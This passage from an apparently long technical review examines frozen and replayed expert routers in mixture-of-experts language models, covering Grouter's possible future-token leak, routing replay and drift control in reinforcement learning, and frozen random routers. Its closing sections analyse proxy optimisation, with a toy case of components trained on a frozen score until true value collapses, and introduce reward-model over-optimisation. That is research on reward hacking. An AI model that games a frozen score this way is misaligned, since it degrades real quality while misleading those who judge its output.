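In the 550-million-parameter model, Grouter matched the baseline's final loss with 23.3% of the data, the headline 4.28-fold saving. Xu and colleagues put the saving for Mini-Qwen3 at 8.3-fold. They estimate that the whole procedure, including distillation, takes 19.1% of the compute that ordinary training needs to reach the same loss.

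These differences are very large for a change of router. Going from Mini-Qwen3's 3 billion parameters to Small-Qwen3's 7 billion lowered the baseline's loss by only 0.107. Replacing the router lowered the loss by about nine times as much, which is about 70 times StableMoE's lead over Switch.

Mini-Qwen3's average score on six language-understanding tests rose by 2.80 points, with gains of up to ten points on individual tests. This improvement, if it holds up, is modest compared with the fall in perplexity from 15.5 to 5.8.

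### Does the router read later tokens?

If a token's routing depends on later tokens, the choice of experts can reveal part of what the model is supposed to predict, as the next-token oracle hash did in the extreme. In "the cat sat on the mat", a router that reads the whole sentence might weight the experts for the second "the" slightly differently than it would if the next word were "sofa". The model could then learn to use that difference to predict the next word.

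The description of Grouter suggests that it reads later tokens. By convention, every token in an encoder block can attend to every other, while a decoder block uses a causal mask that hides later tokens. Xu and colleagues write that the encoder blocks capture "global context", and they attribute the blocks' advantage over decoder blocks to a "global receptive field". They describe no causal mask, and they compute the routes on complete training sequences. They also don't test free generation, where the later tokens don't exist yet. The summary of *Grouter* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 announces a public release of the code, which would show whether a mask is used.

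The routes have ample room for such a leak. Wang and colleagues, who introduced balancing by a bias, calculated the capacity for expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens from the whole sequence. If a fraction $R$ of the experts runs, $K$ per token on average, one layer can leak more than

$$K\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. Nine layers with two of 16 experts give about 50 bits, enough to identify the next token. In their experiments, a leak of this kind lowered the loss by about 10%. Mini-Qwen3's loss was 36% lower with Grouter.

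A choice of 8 experts from 128 can carry up to 40 bits, and the gate weights can carry more. Mini-Qwen3's whole advantage is only 1.4 bits (0.977 nats) per token.

Capacity alone doesn't prove that a leak occurred, and the way Grouter trains is evidence against a large one. Its teacher is an ordinary language model, so the scores it imitates depend only on the current and earlier tokens. A perfect copy of those scores would contain no information about later tokens, so such information could enter only through errors in the copy. Grouter also never learns from the language loss, so training doesn't reward it for passing on the answer.

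Some of Xu and colleagues' own tests also argue against a leak as the whole explanation. They trained Mini-DS-V2-Lite for 10 billion tokens with different versions of the router:

| Router's middle layers | Loss, with position information | Loss, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, standard attention | 3.318 | 3.367 |
| Decoder, standard attention | 3.342 | 3.365 |
| Encoder, compressed attention | 3.356 | 3.360 |
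| Decoder, compressed attention | 3.335 | 3.387 |
| Linear layer, no attention | 3.375 | 3.359 |

With causal decoders, hiding later tokens worsened the result by only 0.024 nats in the standard design and improved it by 0.021 nats in the compressed one. Even the linear version, which processes one token at a time, came within 0.041 nats of the best result.

In another test, Xu and colleagues distilled a Grouter from a 550-million-parameter model they had trained themselves. Over 20 billion tokens, it gave Mini-DS-V2-Lite roughly the same loss as the baseline. If the encoder leaked heavily regardless of its teacher, the loss should have been much lower. But the result also fits poorly with their own explanation, because any frozen router removes the interference between routing and experts, and this one brought little or no gain.

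The table of router versions, however, covers only 10 billion tokens of training. Mini-DS-V2-Lite's loss with Grouter was 3.318 in that test and 2.469 after 30 billion tokens in the main experiment. A fall of 0.849 from three times the data is surprisingly large, and Xu and colleagues also report that Grouter's lead keeps widening. Both results would fit a model that gradually learns to decode weak traces of later tokens, in which case the shorter test would miss most of the effect. Differences in the learning-rate schedule or evaluation could also contribute.

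The modest downstream gain is also consistent with either a leak or better routing. Xu and colleagues appended each possible answer to the question and picked the one with the lowest perplexity. A leak would help the model predict a wrong answer as well as the right one, so most of the benefit would cancel out, leaving a small gain in accuracy despite a large fall in loss. But lower loss from better routing might also do little for small models on these tests, which mostly ask for a yes or a no.

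The published evidence suggests that the router can read later tokens, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them. Until that is known, the validation losses and the 4.28-fold saving are not reliable evidence for freezing a router. A direct test, which would take little compute, is to change the tokens after a given position and see whether the routing at that position changes. If it does, evaluating the model with routes computed only from each prefix would give a loss that can be compared fairly.

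### A shared router with causal attention

Read-ME also uses one router for all layers, but that router's attention is explicitly causal. Cai and colleagues wanted to know, before the main model ran, every expert a token would need, so that the system could load those experts in time and group requests that use the same ones.

They built the experts by pruning a dense model, Llama2-7B-chat. For each domain in the training data, such as books or code, they kept the half or so of the neurons in each feed-forward layer that were most active on that domain. The router is a single Transformer block with 18 million parameters. One of its losses favours the expert whose neurons overlap most with those the dense model would use most for a token. Like the output sizes that Vincenti and colleagues used, this training signal rewards agreement with the dense model rather than better prediction.

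The router and experts then trained together on the language loss, using about a billion tokens. Although Read-ME's router is architecturally separate, this joint training means a proxy could still develop along with the experts. Read-ME scored up to 10.1% higher on MMLU than open dense models of similar size and reduced average response time by up to 6.1%. These results show that routing can happen outside the main model without access to later tokens, but they don't show what freezing would add. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* also preserves causality, by routing each token independently of the others during both training and use.

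### Inherited proxies

A router distilled from a jointly trained teacher copies that teacher's choices, whatever caused them. The distillation loss rewards only agreement with the teacher, not improvement on it. Grouter's teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is one of the models in which Yoon and colleagues found near-random routes on difficult tokens.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a reason to expect the teacher's choices to reflect similarity more than skill. If $R$ is the matrix of a linear router, two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ have scores that differ by

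$$R h-R h'=R(h-h').$$

Tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same router scores, whether or not the same expert is best for both. In five pretrained models, similarity between hidden states accounted for similarity in expert use. A distilled router carries the original model's grouping of tokens into a new model, even if the new model comes to represent those tokens quite differently.

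The inherited score also relates differently to the new experts. In the teacher, the router row and the expert's weights were trained on the same tokens, so a high score predicts a strong reaction from the expert. The new model's expert 17 starts from random weights and has only its index in common with the teacher's expert 17, so its score is initially unrelated to what it can do. The new model inherits a division of the text, and each expert then learns to process the part it receives.

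Freezing stops some proxies from getting worse. An expert can't attract more tokens just because it happens to learn fast, and a Grouter-trained model can't change its representations to steer the selection. But freezing also prevents corrections. Suppose the teacher split numerals between two experts only because one would have been overloaded. A new model might do better with all numerals in one expert, but training on the language loss couldn't move them there. StableMoE could still reduce the weight of a badly chosen expert because its gate keeps learning, while Grouter fixes the weights too.

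The size of the inherited error is unknown, because neither Dai and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared the chosen experts with alternatives on the same tokens. One could get a first estimate by applying Yoon and colleagues' comparison to a model with a frozen router and to an otherwise identical, jointly trained model, provided both routers see only earlier tokens.

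## Fixed expert routes in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

StableMoE and Grouter fix the routing during pretraining. Engineers also fix routes later, when they adapt a pretrained model by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) or reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers). In reinforcement learning, they do this mainly because mixtures of experts sometimes collapse partway through a run, and inconsistent routing seems to be a major cause.

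### How the same token reaches different experts

Reinforcement learning systems for language models usually consist of two programs. An inference engine such as SGLang generates the answers, and a training engine such as Megatron processes them again to compute the update. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and an answer's advantage $A$ is its reward compared with the group's average. For each token $y_t$, training then maximises

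$$\min\left(w_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model.

This works only if the training engine can reproduce what the inference engine did. But the two engines add numbers in different orders, and sometimes at different precision, so their results differ slightly. These differences barely affect a dense model, but in a mixture of experts they can change which experts are selected. Suppose only one slot is left for experts 4 and 5, which score 1.0002 and 1.0001 in the inference engine but 1.0001 and 1.0002 in the training engine. Training then updates expert 5, even though expert 4 helped produce the answer.

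Routes also differ when the model itself has changed. Engineers often split a batch of answers across several updates, so the later updates use answers from an older version of the model. In asynchronous training, generation continues while the model trains, which can make the answers even older.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the numerical effect alone in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and then ran the same text through Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed between the two, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

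This is probably the most direct evidence that freezing a router's parameters does not freeze its routes. The router had the same parameters in both engines, and only the hidden states it read were different. A linear router with rows $r_i$ and $r_j$ ranks expert $i$ above expert $j$ when $(r_i-r_j)\cdot h>0$. A change $\delta$ in the hidden state reverses the order if

$$(r_i-r_j)\cdot\delta<-(r_i-r_j)\cdot h.$$

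Ma and colleagues compared two engines at a single moment and found that numerical differences were enough to change about one routing decision in ten. Training the layers below a frozen router also changes $h$, probably by more over a long run. No published measurement seems to follow individual tokens' routes through training with a frozen router.

Engineers have three remedies, which hold different things fixed:

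| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the router | The router's parameters | Hidden states, and through them the chosen experts and gate weights |
| Replaying routes | The experts used for each recorded token during the update | The router's parameters, the gate weights and the routes of future answers |
| Limiting drift | Nothing; training gives less or no weight to text whose routes have shifted | Everything |

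### Replaying recorded routes

DeepSeek calls its version of replay Keep Routing. The inference engine records which experts it used, and the training engine has to use the same ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes this as crucial for stable reinforcement learning of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025, but gives no figures for its effect.

Ma and colleagues published such figures for the same idea, which they call rollout routing replay. If $I_i$ is 1 for the experts that ran during generation and 0 for the others, the training engine uses the gate weights

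$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is its own current score for expert $i$. The set comes from the recording, but the weights do not, so the router continues to learn.

An earlier form of replay records the routes in the training engine just before the updates begin. It corrects for changes in the model between updates but not for differences between the engines, so it has no effect if each batch gets only one update. Ma and colleagues' version corrects for both. It reduced the KL divergence between the two engines' token probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters.

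They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics for up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four tests and the step at which training collapsed, if it did. TIS (truncated importance sampling) reweights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped at 2, without changing the routes. GSPO replaces GRPO's per-token ratio with a single ratio for the whole answer.

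| Method | Fine-tuned model, 8 updates per batch | Fine-tuned model, 1 update | Base model, 1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.84 (step 120) | 62.23 (step 60) | 61.69 (step 105) |
| GRPO with TIS | – | 66.24 (step 105) | 69.22 |
| GSPO | 66.76 | – | – |
| GRPO with replay | 68.05 | 71.83 | 70.73 |

No run with replay collapsed. Replay also prevented a collapse in a software engineering task, where the score rose from 31.8 to 38.6, and it slowed training by only about 3%. Scores were higher partly because the runs trained for longer, since a run that collapses at step 60 has few good checkpoints to choose from. Where another method also remained stable, replay scored one to two points higher.

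Other teams disagree about how much replay matters. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixtures of experts for stable reinforcement learning. *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the reward curve unchanged. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that replay may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, which has many other sources of mismatch. The number of active experts may partly explain the disagreement. With one expert per token, a different routing choice replaces the layer's whole routed output, whereas with eight it usually replaces only the expert with the smallest weight.

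### Freezing the router's parameters

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, compares two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in whether the router is frozen. With a trainable router, the load in one layer of 384 experts became very uneven within 20 steps. The busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%. With a frozen router, these figures stayed near 5.5 times and 1%.

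The team then took the model from step 20 and restored only the router's original parameters. The load returned almost to its initial balance, and benchmark scores did not change, so the router had apparently learned nothing in those 20 steps that the benchmarks could detect. The restored router must have sent many tokens to different experts, so the scores were insensitive to a large change in selection.

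These load figures are little evidence of how individual tokens were routed. If two equally common kinds of token swapped experts, each of those tokens would have a new route, but the load would stay the same. The team evidently did not rely on freezing to keep routes fixed, because it also aligned the routes between its two engines. Freezing also did not prevent local imbalance. In one small part of a batch, a group of processors received over 30 times the average load, although the whole batch was fairly balanced.

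In contrast, *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that freezing the router did not stabilize training enough, and neither did copying the previous model's router scores or reusing its choice of experts. The paper argues that such rigid control prevents the router from adapting. But the experiments used a 385-million-parameter model with one active expert out of eight, trained on a number puzzle. The replay also used routes from the previous version of the model, so it may not have corrected for differences between the engines.

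### Limiting how far routes drift

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted. For each token, they compare the current router probabilities $r$ of the previously chosen experts with the old ones, over $L$ layers and $K$ experts per layer:

$$\gamma=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\log\frac{r_{\ell,k}}{r^{\text{old}}_{\ell,k}}\right|\right).$$

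$\gamma$ is 0.5 if all of these probabilities halve, but 0.986 if they halve in only one of 48 layers, so the method reacts mainly to widespread shifts. A stop-gradient turns $\gamma$ into a fixed weight. Without the stop-gradient, training could raise $\gamma$ by changing the router's scores, and the small model collapsed after about 40 steps. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method averaged 77.1 on five mathematics tests, compared with 76.4 for GSPO and 71.5 for GRPO.

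Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, remove whole answers instead. For each layer, they calculate what share of an answer's routing decisions went to each expert, once with the recorded routes ($u^{\mu}$) and once with the current ones ($u^{\pi}$). The drift score is the average difference:

$$D=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac12\sum_e\left|u^{\mu}_\ell(e)-u^{\pi}_\ell(e)\right|.$$

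Before each update, they drop the 8% of answers with the highest scores among answers of similar length. They train on the rest using the current routes, without replay. Because the score compares totals, it can miss route changes. If one token moves from expert A to B and another moves from B to A, both routes have changed but $D$ is zero.

Jin and colleagues' objection to replay concerns the gradients. If the current router would pick an expert that is missing from the recorded route, replay gives that expert and its router score no gradient from this token. In the earlier example with three experts and a target of 1, suppose the recorded route was experts 1 and 2, but the router would now choose 1 and 3, with equal gate weights:

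| | Replayed route (1 and 2) | Current route (1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient on expert 2's output | −0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient on expert 3's output | 0 | −0.05 |
| Gradient on expert 3's score | 0 | −0.005 |

Replay would keep training expert 2 and give the router no reason to prefer expert 3. *PR2* (2026) raises the same concern and tries to predict the updated routes. Jin and colleagues call the difference between the two gradients a bias, which assumes that the current route is the correct one. Ma and colleagues see the current route as the source of error, because it trains experts that did not help produce the answer. Their argument is stronger when rounding has changed the choice between nearly tied experts, and Jin and colleagues' is stronger when the router has learned something since the answer was generated. With either route, an expert outside the selected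 set still gets no gradient, as in ordinary joint training.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figures are the mean of the best accuracies on the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

| Method | 1 update per batch | 4 updates | 16 updates | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.5% | 56.5% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Replay | 70.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
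| TIS | 75.7% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 59.9% |
| TIS with drift control | 75.5% | 67.0% | 72.1% | 65.4% |

Drift control made no difference when the answers were fresh and added about five points when they were most out of date. On logic puzzles, it raised accuracy from 78.2% to 86.1% with 16 updates, but in asynchronous training it scored slightly below both TIS and replay.

The comparison with replay is not entirely fair, because Jin and colleagues combined drift control with TIS but tested replay without TIS. With 16 updates, TIS alone accounts for 12 of the 17 points by which the combination beat replay. Their inference engine also used 8-bit numbers while their training engine used 16-bit ones, and replay leaves much of the resulting error in place because it corrects only the choice of experts. Hidden states, scores and expert parameters can all still differ when the routes match (*Stale but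 Stable*, 2026).

Replay's gain over plain GRPO was larger with 16 updates than with one, which one would not expect if outdated routes were replay's main weakness. A control that dropped 8% of answers at random would show whether the drift score itself caused the improvement.

### A round-robin router in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has no recorded answers to replay, but specialised data can overload a few experts. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER-MoE*, compare learned routing with what they call a fixed router. This is not a frozen copy of the learned router. It ignores the text and assigns experts in turn by position:

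$$e_{t,j}=1+\big((tK+j)\bmod E\big),\qquad j=0,\dots,K-1.$$

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has $E=384$ routed experts and uses $K=6$ per token. Position 0 therefore gets experts 1 to 6, position 1 gets experts 7 to 12, and the pattern repeats every 64 positions. This assignment resembles the position hash that Roller and colleagues found worse than having no experts.

CIPHER-MoE was tested by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on operations research problems. Ordinary training ran out of memory before the first step, so the fixed router was compared only with CIPHER-MoE, the paper's own method. CIPHER-MoE keeps the learned router but limits how many tokens each expert processes. An overloaded expert keeps the tokens most similar to its router row and drops the others, which makes similarity an explicit proxy for usefulness. An additional loss favours experts on nearby processors.

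| Benchmark | Fixed router | CIPHER-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 89.27% | 92.04% |
| OptiBench | 64.67% | 65.33% |
| Bench4Opt, feasibility | 74.42% | 67.44% |
| Bench4Opt, operations research | 54.31% | 59.14% |
| Weighted average | 68.59% | 69.02% |

The overall difference is tiny. The scores are consistent with test sets of 289, 600, 344 and 394 questions, so the difference would be seven correct answers out of 1,627. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the router, because CIPHER-MoE limits each expert's load and trains with the additional loss. Li and colleagues ran CIPHER-MoE with batches of 256 and of 8,192 examples, but they don't state which run produced these scores or what batch size the fixed router used.

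The comparison is cleaner for the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because ordinary training fitted in memory. The model trained with the fixed router scored 0.6 to 4.2 points lower on all four benchmarks, but each training step took 28 seconds instead of 39. These drops are surprisingly small for a routing rule that ignores the text. One possible explanation is that the learned router was restored for the tests, but Li and colleagues don't say whether it was. If it was, the scores would show how well the experts work after training on arbitrary tokens, rather than how well a model works with arbitrary routes.

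### Stable routes and good routes

These studies all evaluate routing by stability, load or benchmark scores. None compares the chosen experts with alternatives on the same token, so none measures selection regret. Much of the evidence comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, where Yoon and colleagues found that the router's choices on difficult tokens were close to random. Replay preserves even these choices, which makes the update consistent with the answer whether or not the choices were good.

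*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) better isolates the effect of expert selection, using a trained model that always runs eight experts. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity on WikiText by 49.7%. Sampling the experts from the router's distribution raised it by 310%, and choosing them uniformly at random raised it by 1,667%. These results show that the router's choices are far better than chance overall, but not that they are the best available.

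A similar test could run the routers from before and after reinforcement learning on the same new questions, with the final experts held fixed, and compare the rewards. Xiaomi ran nearly this test with the restored router and found no difference in benchmark scores after 20 steps.

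## Does freezing a selector move proxy optimisation into the components?

A frozen selector can't learn a new proxy, but the rest of the model keeps training. The worry is relocation, in which the parts that still learn come to serve the selector's score instead of the external objective. What the selector reads determines which parts could do this:

| What the frozen selector reads | Parts that can change the selection | Example |
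|---|---|---|
| The raw input | None | A hash of the token |
| Hidden states | The layers below the selector | A router with frozen weights |
| The components' outputs | The components themselves | A reward model that ranks finished answers |

Freezing a selector moves proxy optimisation into the components only if they can influence the selector's score and training rewards them for the score itself. Ordinary training with a frozen router doesn't reward them for the score, but reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model does. There is direct evidence for the claim about reward models, while the claim about routers is supported mostly by derivations and a few indirect experiments.

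### Fixed selection does not fix influence

A hash fixes which expert runs, but training can still change the expert's influence on the output, even if its gate weight $g_i$ is fixed. This is because the layer adds the product $g_iE_i(h)$, and training can change $E_i(h)$. Suppose two experts have fixed gate weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and outputs of equal size. If training multiplies the second expert's output matrix by nine, both contribute equally.

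A small gate weight slows this down. The gradient on the expert's output is $g_i\,\partial L/\partial y$, and the layer multiplies any resulting change by $g_i$ again. If the outputs are free parameters and training uses plain gradient descent, the contribution changes at a rate proportional to $g_i^2$. The second expert's contribution would change 81 times more slowly than the first's. AdamW rescales gradients, which would bring the ratio closer to nine.

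The softmax routing model that Xu and colleagues studied gives a similar result if its routing weights $p_i$ are frozen. With one target $y^*$ and an expert learning rate of $\eta$, their equation for the experts implies

$$\frac{d}{dt}(y-y^*)=-\eta\Big(\sum_i p_i^2\Big)(y-y^*).$$

The error shrinks exponentially whatever the fixed weights are. The weights affect only the rate, which is $\eta$ if one expert has all the weight and $\eta/8$ if eight experts share it equally.

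Rescaling an expert changes its influence on all tokens equally, but the expert's internal gates can change that influence token by token. In the usual expert design, the factor $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}}h)$ multiplies every neuron and can be close to zero. An expert that a table assigns to "bank" could respond strongly when the context is about money and hardly at all when it is about a river. If several experts run, their internal gates can shift influence from one to another.

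This fits Ahrac and colleagues' finding that experts use the information the router selects on. But internal gates can't activate an expert that the table left out. The gates also learn from the task loss, so this kind of selection inside an expert is ordinary learning.

### The gradient through a frozen router

As with the frozen random routers that Fan and colleagues tested, the layers below can steer any frozen router that reads hidden states, because the gradient still flows through its fixed rows $r_j$. The layer's output $y$ depends on the hidden state $h$ in two ways, through the experts' inputs and through the scores $z_j=r_j\cdot h$. Since $\partial z_j/\partial h=r_j$, the chain rule gives

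$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in S}g_i\left(\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}}_{\text{through the experts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,r_j}_{\text{through the router}},$$

plus whatever reaches $h$ through connections that skip the layer. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, derived this split for learned routers. It holds equally for frozen ones, because it doesn't depend on whether $r_j$ changes afterwards.

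In the earlier example with three experts, the score gradients were −0.075 for expert 1 and +0.075 for expert 2. The router term is then $-0.075(r_1-r_2)$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ along it moves the hidden state by

$$\Delta h=0.075\,\eta\,(r_1-r_2).$$

This raises expert 1's score relative to expert 2's by $0.075\,\eta\,\|r_1-r_2\|^2$. Training the router would also have shifted the scores towards expert 1. In a real model the hidden state is not a parameter, so the layers below have to produce the shift, and their parameters are also used for all other tokens.

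Steering a frozen router has the same limitation as training one, because the update still doesn't depend on the output of expert 3, which did not run. Expert 3's score changes by $0.075\,\eta\,(r_3\cdot r_1-r_3\cdot r_2)$, so it rises if expert 3's row resembles expert 1's more than expert 2's. With random rows, that resemblance is due to chance.

If the softmax covers only the selected experts, their score gradients sum to zero, so the router term is a combination of differences between rows of the router's weight matrix. The term therefore lies in the set of directions in which changing the hidden state can alter the experts' relative scores, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls the router-control subspace. With 128 experts and 2,048-dimensional hidden states, this subspace has at most 127 dimensions.

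Chi and colleagues worry that the router term pulls hidden states towards the rows of the experts that process them, which would make the model's representations less varied. The formula only partly supports this, because with one active expert, training moves $h$ towards that expert's row when more of the expert's output would lower the loss, and away from it otherwise.

### What a stop-gradient on the router's input leaves

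A stop-gradient on the router's input $h$ removes the router term from the gradient, so training no longer pushes $h$ directly towards particular experts. Constant gate weights have the same effect, because the top-$k$ choice passes no gradient. The term through the experts remains, so the layers below still change $h$, and the router's choices change with it. Even rounding differences between two engines changed about a tenth of routing decisions in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

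The remaining push may also depend partly on the router. The geometric coupling that Ahrac and colleagues described suggests that an expert's input weights have a component along $r_i$. The gradient through the expert is a combination of those weights, so it can move $h$ along $r_i$, though possibly with the wrong sign.

### Experiments with frozen random routers

*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) removes the router's matrix. In a layer with eight experts, eight fixed coordinates of the hidden state serve directly as the scores. This is equivalent to a frozen router whose rows each pick out one coordinate.

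The router's function moves into the layer below. If that layer adds $Wa$ to the hidden state, then coordinate $j$ receives $w_j\cdot a$, where $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W$. Apart from normalisation, $w_j$ acts as a router row and is trained by the same score gradient.

Mohamud and colleagues trained language models of GPT-2's size with two of eight experts active in every layer and no load-balancing loss:

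| Scores come from | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Accuracy, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 26.7 | 19.3 | 38.5% |
| Frozen random projection | 27.0 | 20.1 | 38.9% |
| Fixed coordinates of the hidden state | 27.4 | 18.9 | 39.0% |
| New random numbers at every pass | 34.6 | 35.0 | 32.8% |
| No experts | 33.6 | 31.6 | 33.3% |

In a repeat of the comparison with three training runs each, the average validation loss was 2.711 for the learned router and 2.712 for the fixed coordinates. In another model, adding a load-balancing loss reduced the learned router's loss from 2.842 to 2.821, but the fixed coordinates' loss only from 2.838 to 2.833. So the two may have tied partly because the learned router was not performing as well as it could.

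Mohamud and colleagues conclude that the model places routing information in the chosen coordinates. In their plots, tokens that go to different experts form clearer groups in those coordinates than in others. But the coordinate with the highest value determines the expert, so some separation is guaranteed. A fairer control would plot other coordinates and colour each token by which of those has the highest value.

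Good performance doesn't prove steering either, because a random projection already gives similar hidden states similar scores and so sends similar tokens to the same experts. Training the same frozen router with and without a stop-gradient on its input would show how much steering adds to performance. Mohamud and colleagues don't report this comparison.

In *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a frozen random router. They describe its assignments as "implicitly optimized" because the hidden states it receives keep changing. Their method, SMoE-Dropout, starts with two active experts and gradually adds more until all of them run. On the text benchmark enwik8, it reached 1.149 bits per character, compared with 1.190 for a learned router and 1.162 for a dense model. But the tests ran every expert, even in the learned-router model, which had trained with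 a fixed, smaller number. The routers therefore only set how much each expert contributed, so the comparison provides little evidence about selection.

A more relevant test compared different kinds of random routing. The frozen router beat both a hash and fully random assignment, by 0.03 to 1.70 bits per character depending on how many parameters were active. Its advantage over the hash could come from layers steering the router, which they can't do with a hash, or just from the context available to a router that reads hidden states.

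Fan and colleagues also froze random routers that send a whole sequence to the same experts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.60 with these frozen routers, compared with 10.67 for learned routing and 11.69 when they redrew the router at every step. These are single runs, but they match the pattern for routing individual tokens.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports less favourable results for small transformers with four experts. They were trained on modular addition, where test accuracy often jumps long after the model has memorised its training examples. With a learned router, all five runs reached 99% accuracy within 10,000 passes over the data. With a frozen random router, four runs needed about 25,000 to 40,000 passes, and the fifth was still at chance after 40,000.

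The same paper measured how the trained networks divide the work between attention and feed-forward layers and found no significant difference between learned and random routing. This is mild evidence against the idea that attention layers take over the work of a router that can't learn. The speed difference is harder to interpret. A dense model with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, took only about 2,100 passes, so learning speed on this task depends on regularisation as well as routing.

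Some designs freeze only part of the selector. *HyperRouter* (2023), which builds on SMoE-Dropout, uses a frozen network to generate the router's weights from a trainable vector. Training can still change the router by changing the vector, but only in ways the frozen network allows.

### When steering becomes proxy optimisation

Steering a frozen router towards lower external loss is not a fault, since a good router would make the same change. Suppose that the full training loss is $L+\lambda P$, where $L$ is the external loss and $P$ is an extra loss on the selector's scores. A parameter $\theta$ below the frozen router then has the gradient

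$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\lambda\sum_j\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_j}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial\theta}.$$

If $\lambda=0$, all steering comes from the external loss. That steering can still be wrong, because the loss compares only the experts that ran and uses only training data, but joint training ordinarily has these limits. Proxy optimisation moves into the components only if a second term trains the layers below to produce scores that do better under $P$.

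Chi and colleagues provide a clear example, although they don't describe it this way. When they fine-tuned their models, they froze the routers and the experts but kept the load-balancing loss. That loss could no longer change the router's weights, so it could act only on the layers that produce the hidden states. For one token, with $p_j$ the router's probability for expert $j$ and $f_j$ the expert's share of the load, the gradient on $h$ is proportional to

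$$\sum_j p_j\Big(f_j-\sum_i p_if_i\Big)r_j.$$

Training moves $h$ away from the rows of busy experts and towards those of idle ones, regardless of what the experts output. It therefore optimises the rest of the network, instead of the router, for the balancing proxy.

The balancing loss apparently did no harm. Chi and colleagues report that keeping it improved fine-tuning, though they give no figures for that comparison. Freezing the routers and experts raised accuracy on XNLI, a test of language understanding, from 71.7% to 72.2%. But gradients from a selector's loss can harm the backbone, as Lai and colleagues found when an indexer's KL loss reached it.

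### Training components to win a frozen score

When the selector scores finished outputs, the components can change their scores directly. Take two components, A and B, that write answers. Each answer has a basic quality $c$ and an amount of added detail $x$. Some detail makes an answer more useful, but too much makes it worse:

$$\text{true value}=c+x-\tfrac12x^2,\qquad\text{frozen score}=c+x.$$

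The scorer learned from answers with little detail, where the two formulas nearly agree. A starts with $c=1.0$ and $x=0$, and B with $c=0.8$ and $x=0.4$. The selector always picks the answer with the higher score.

| Training | Score of A | Score of B | Value of A | Value of B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.12 | B |
| On the score, until each $x$ has risen by 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.42 | 1.30 | B |
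| On the score, until each $x$ has risen by 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 0.32 | B |
| On the true value, until it stops improving | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.50 | 1.30 | A |

At first the selector makes the right choice. Training on the score then improves both answers, but more detail always raises the score, so training never stops adding it. By the end, the chosen answer's score has risen from 1.2 to 3.2, while its value has fallen from 1.12 to 0.32. Selection regret has risen from zero to 0.68, although the selector never changed.

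In the last row, the selector uses the same flawed score, but the components train on the true value. Both stop at $x=1$, and the selector picks the better answer. Components can influence a selector that reads their outputs, but here they go wrong only when training rewards them for the score.

### Over-optimisation of frozen reward models

Reward models are a well-studied real case. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It can act as a selector, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$ sampling), or supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

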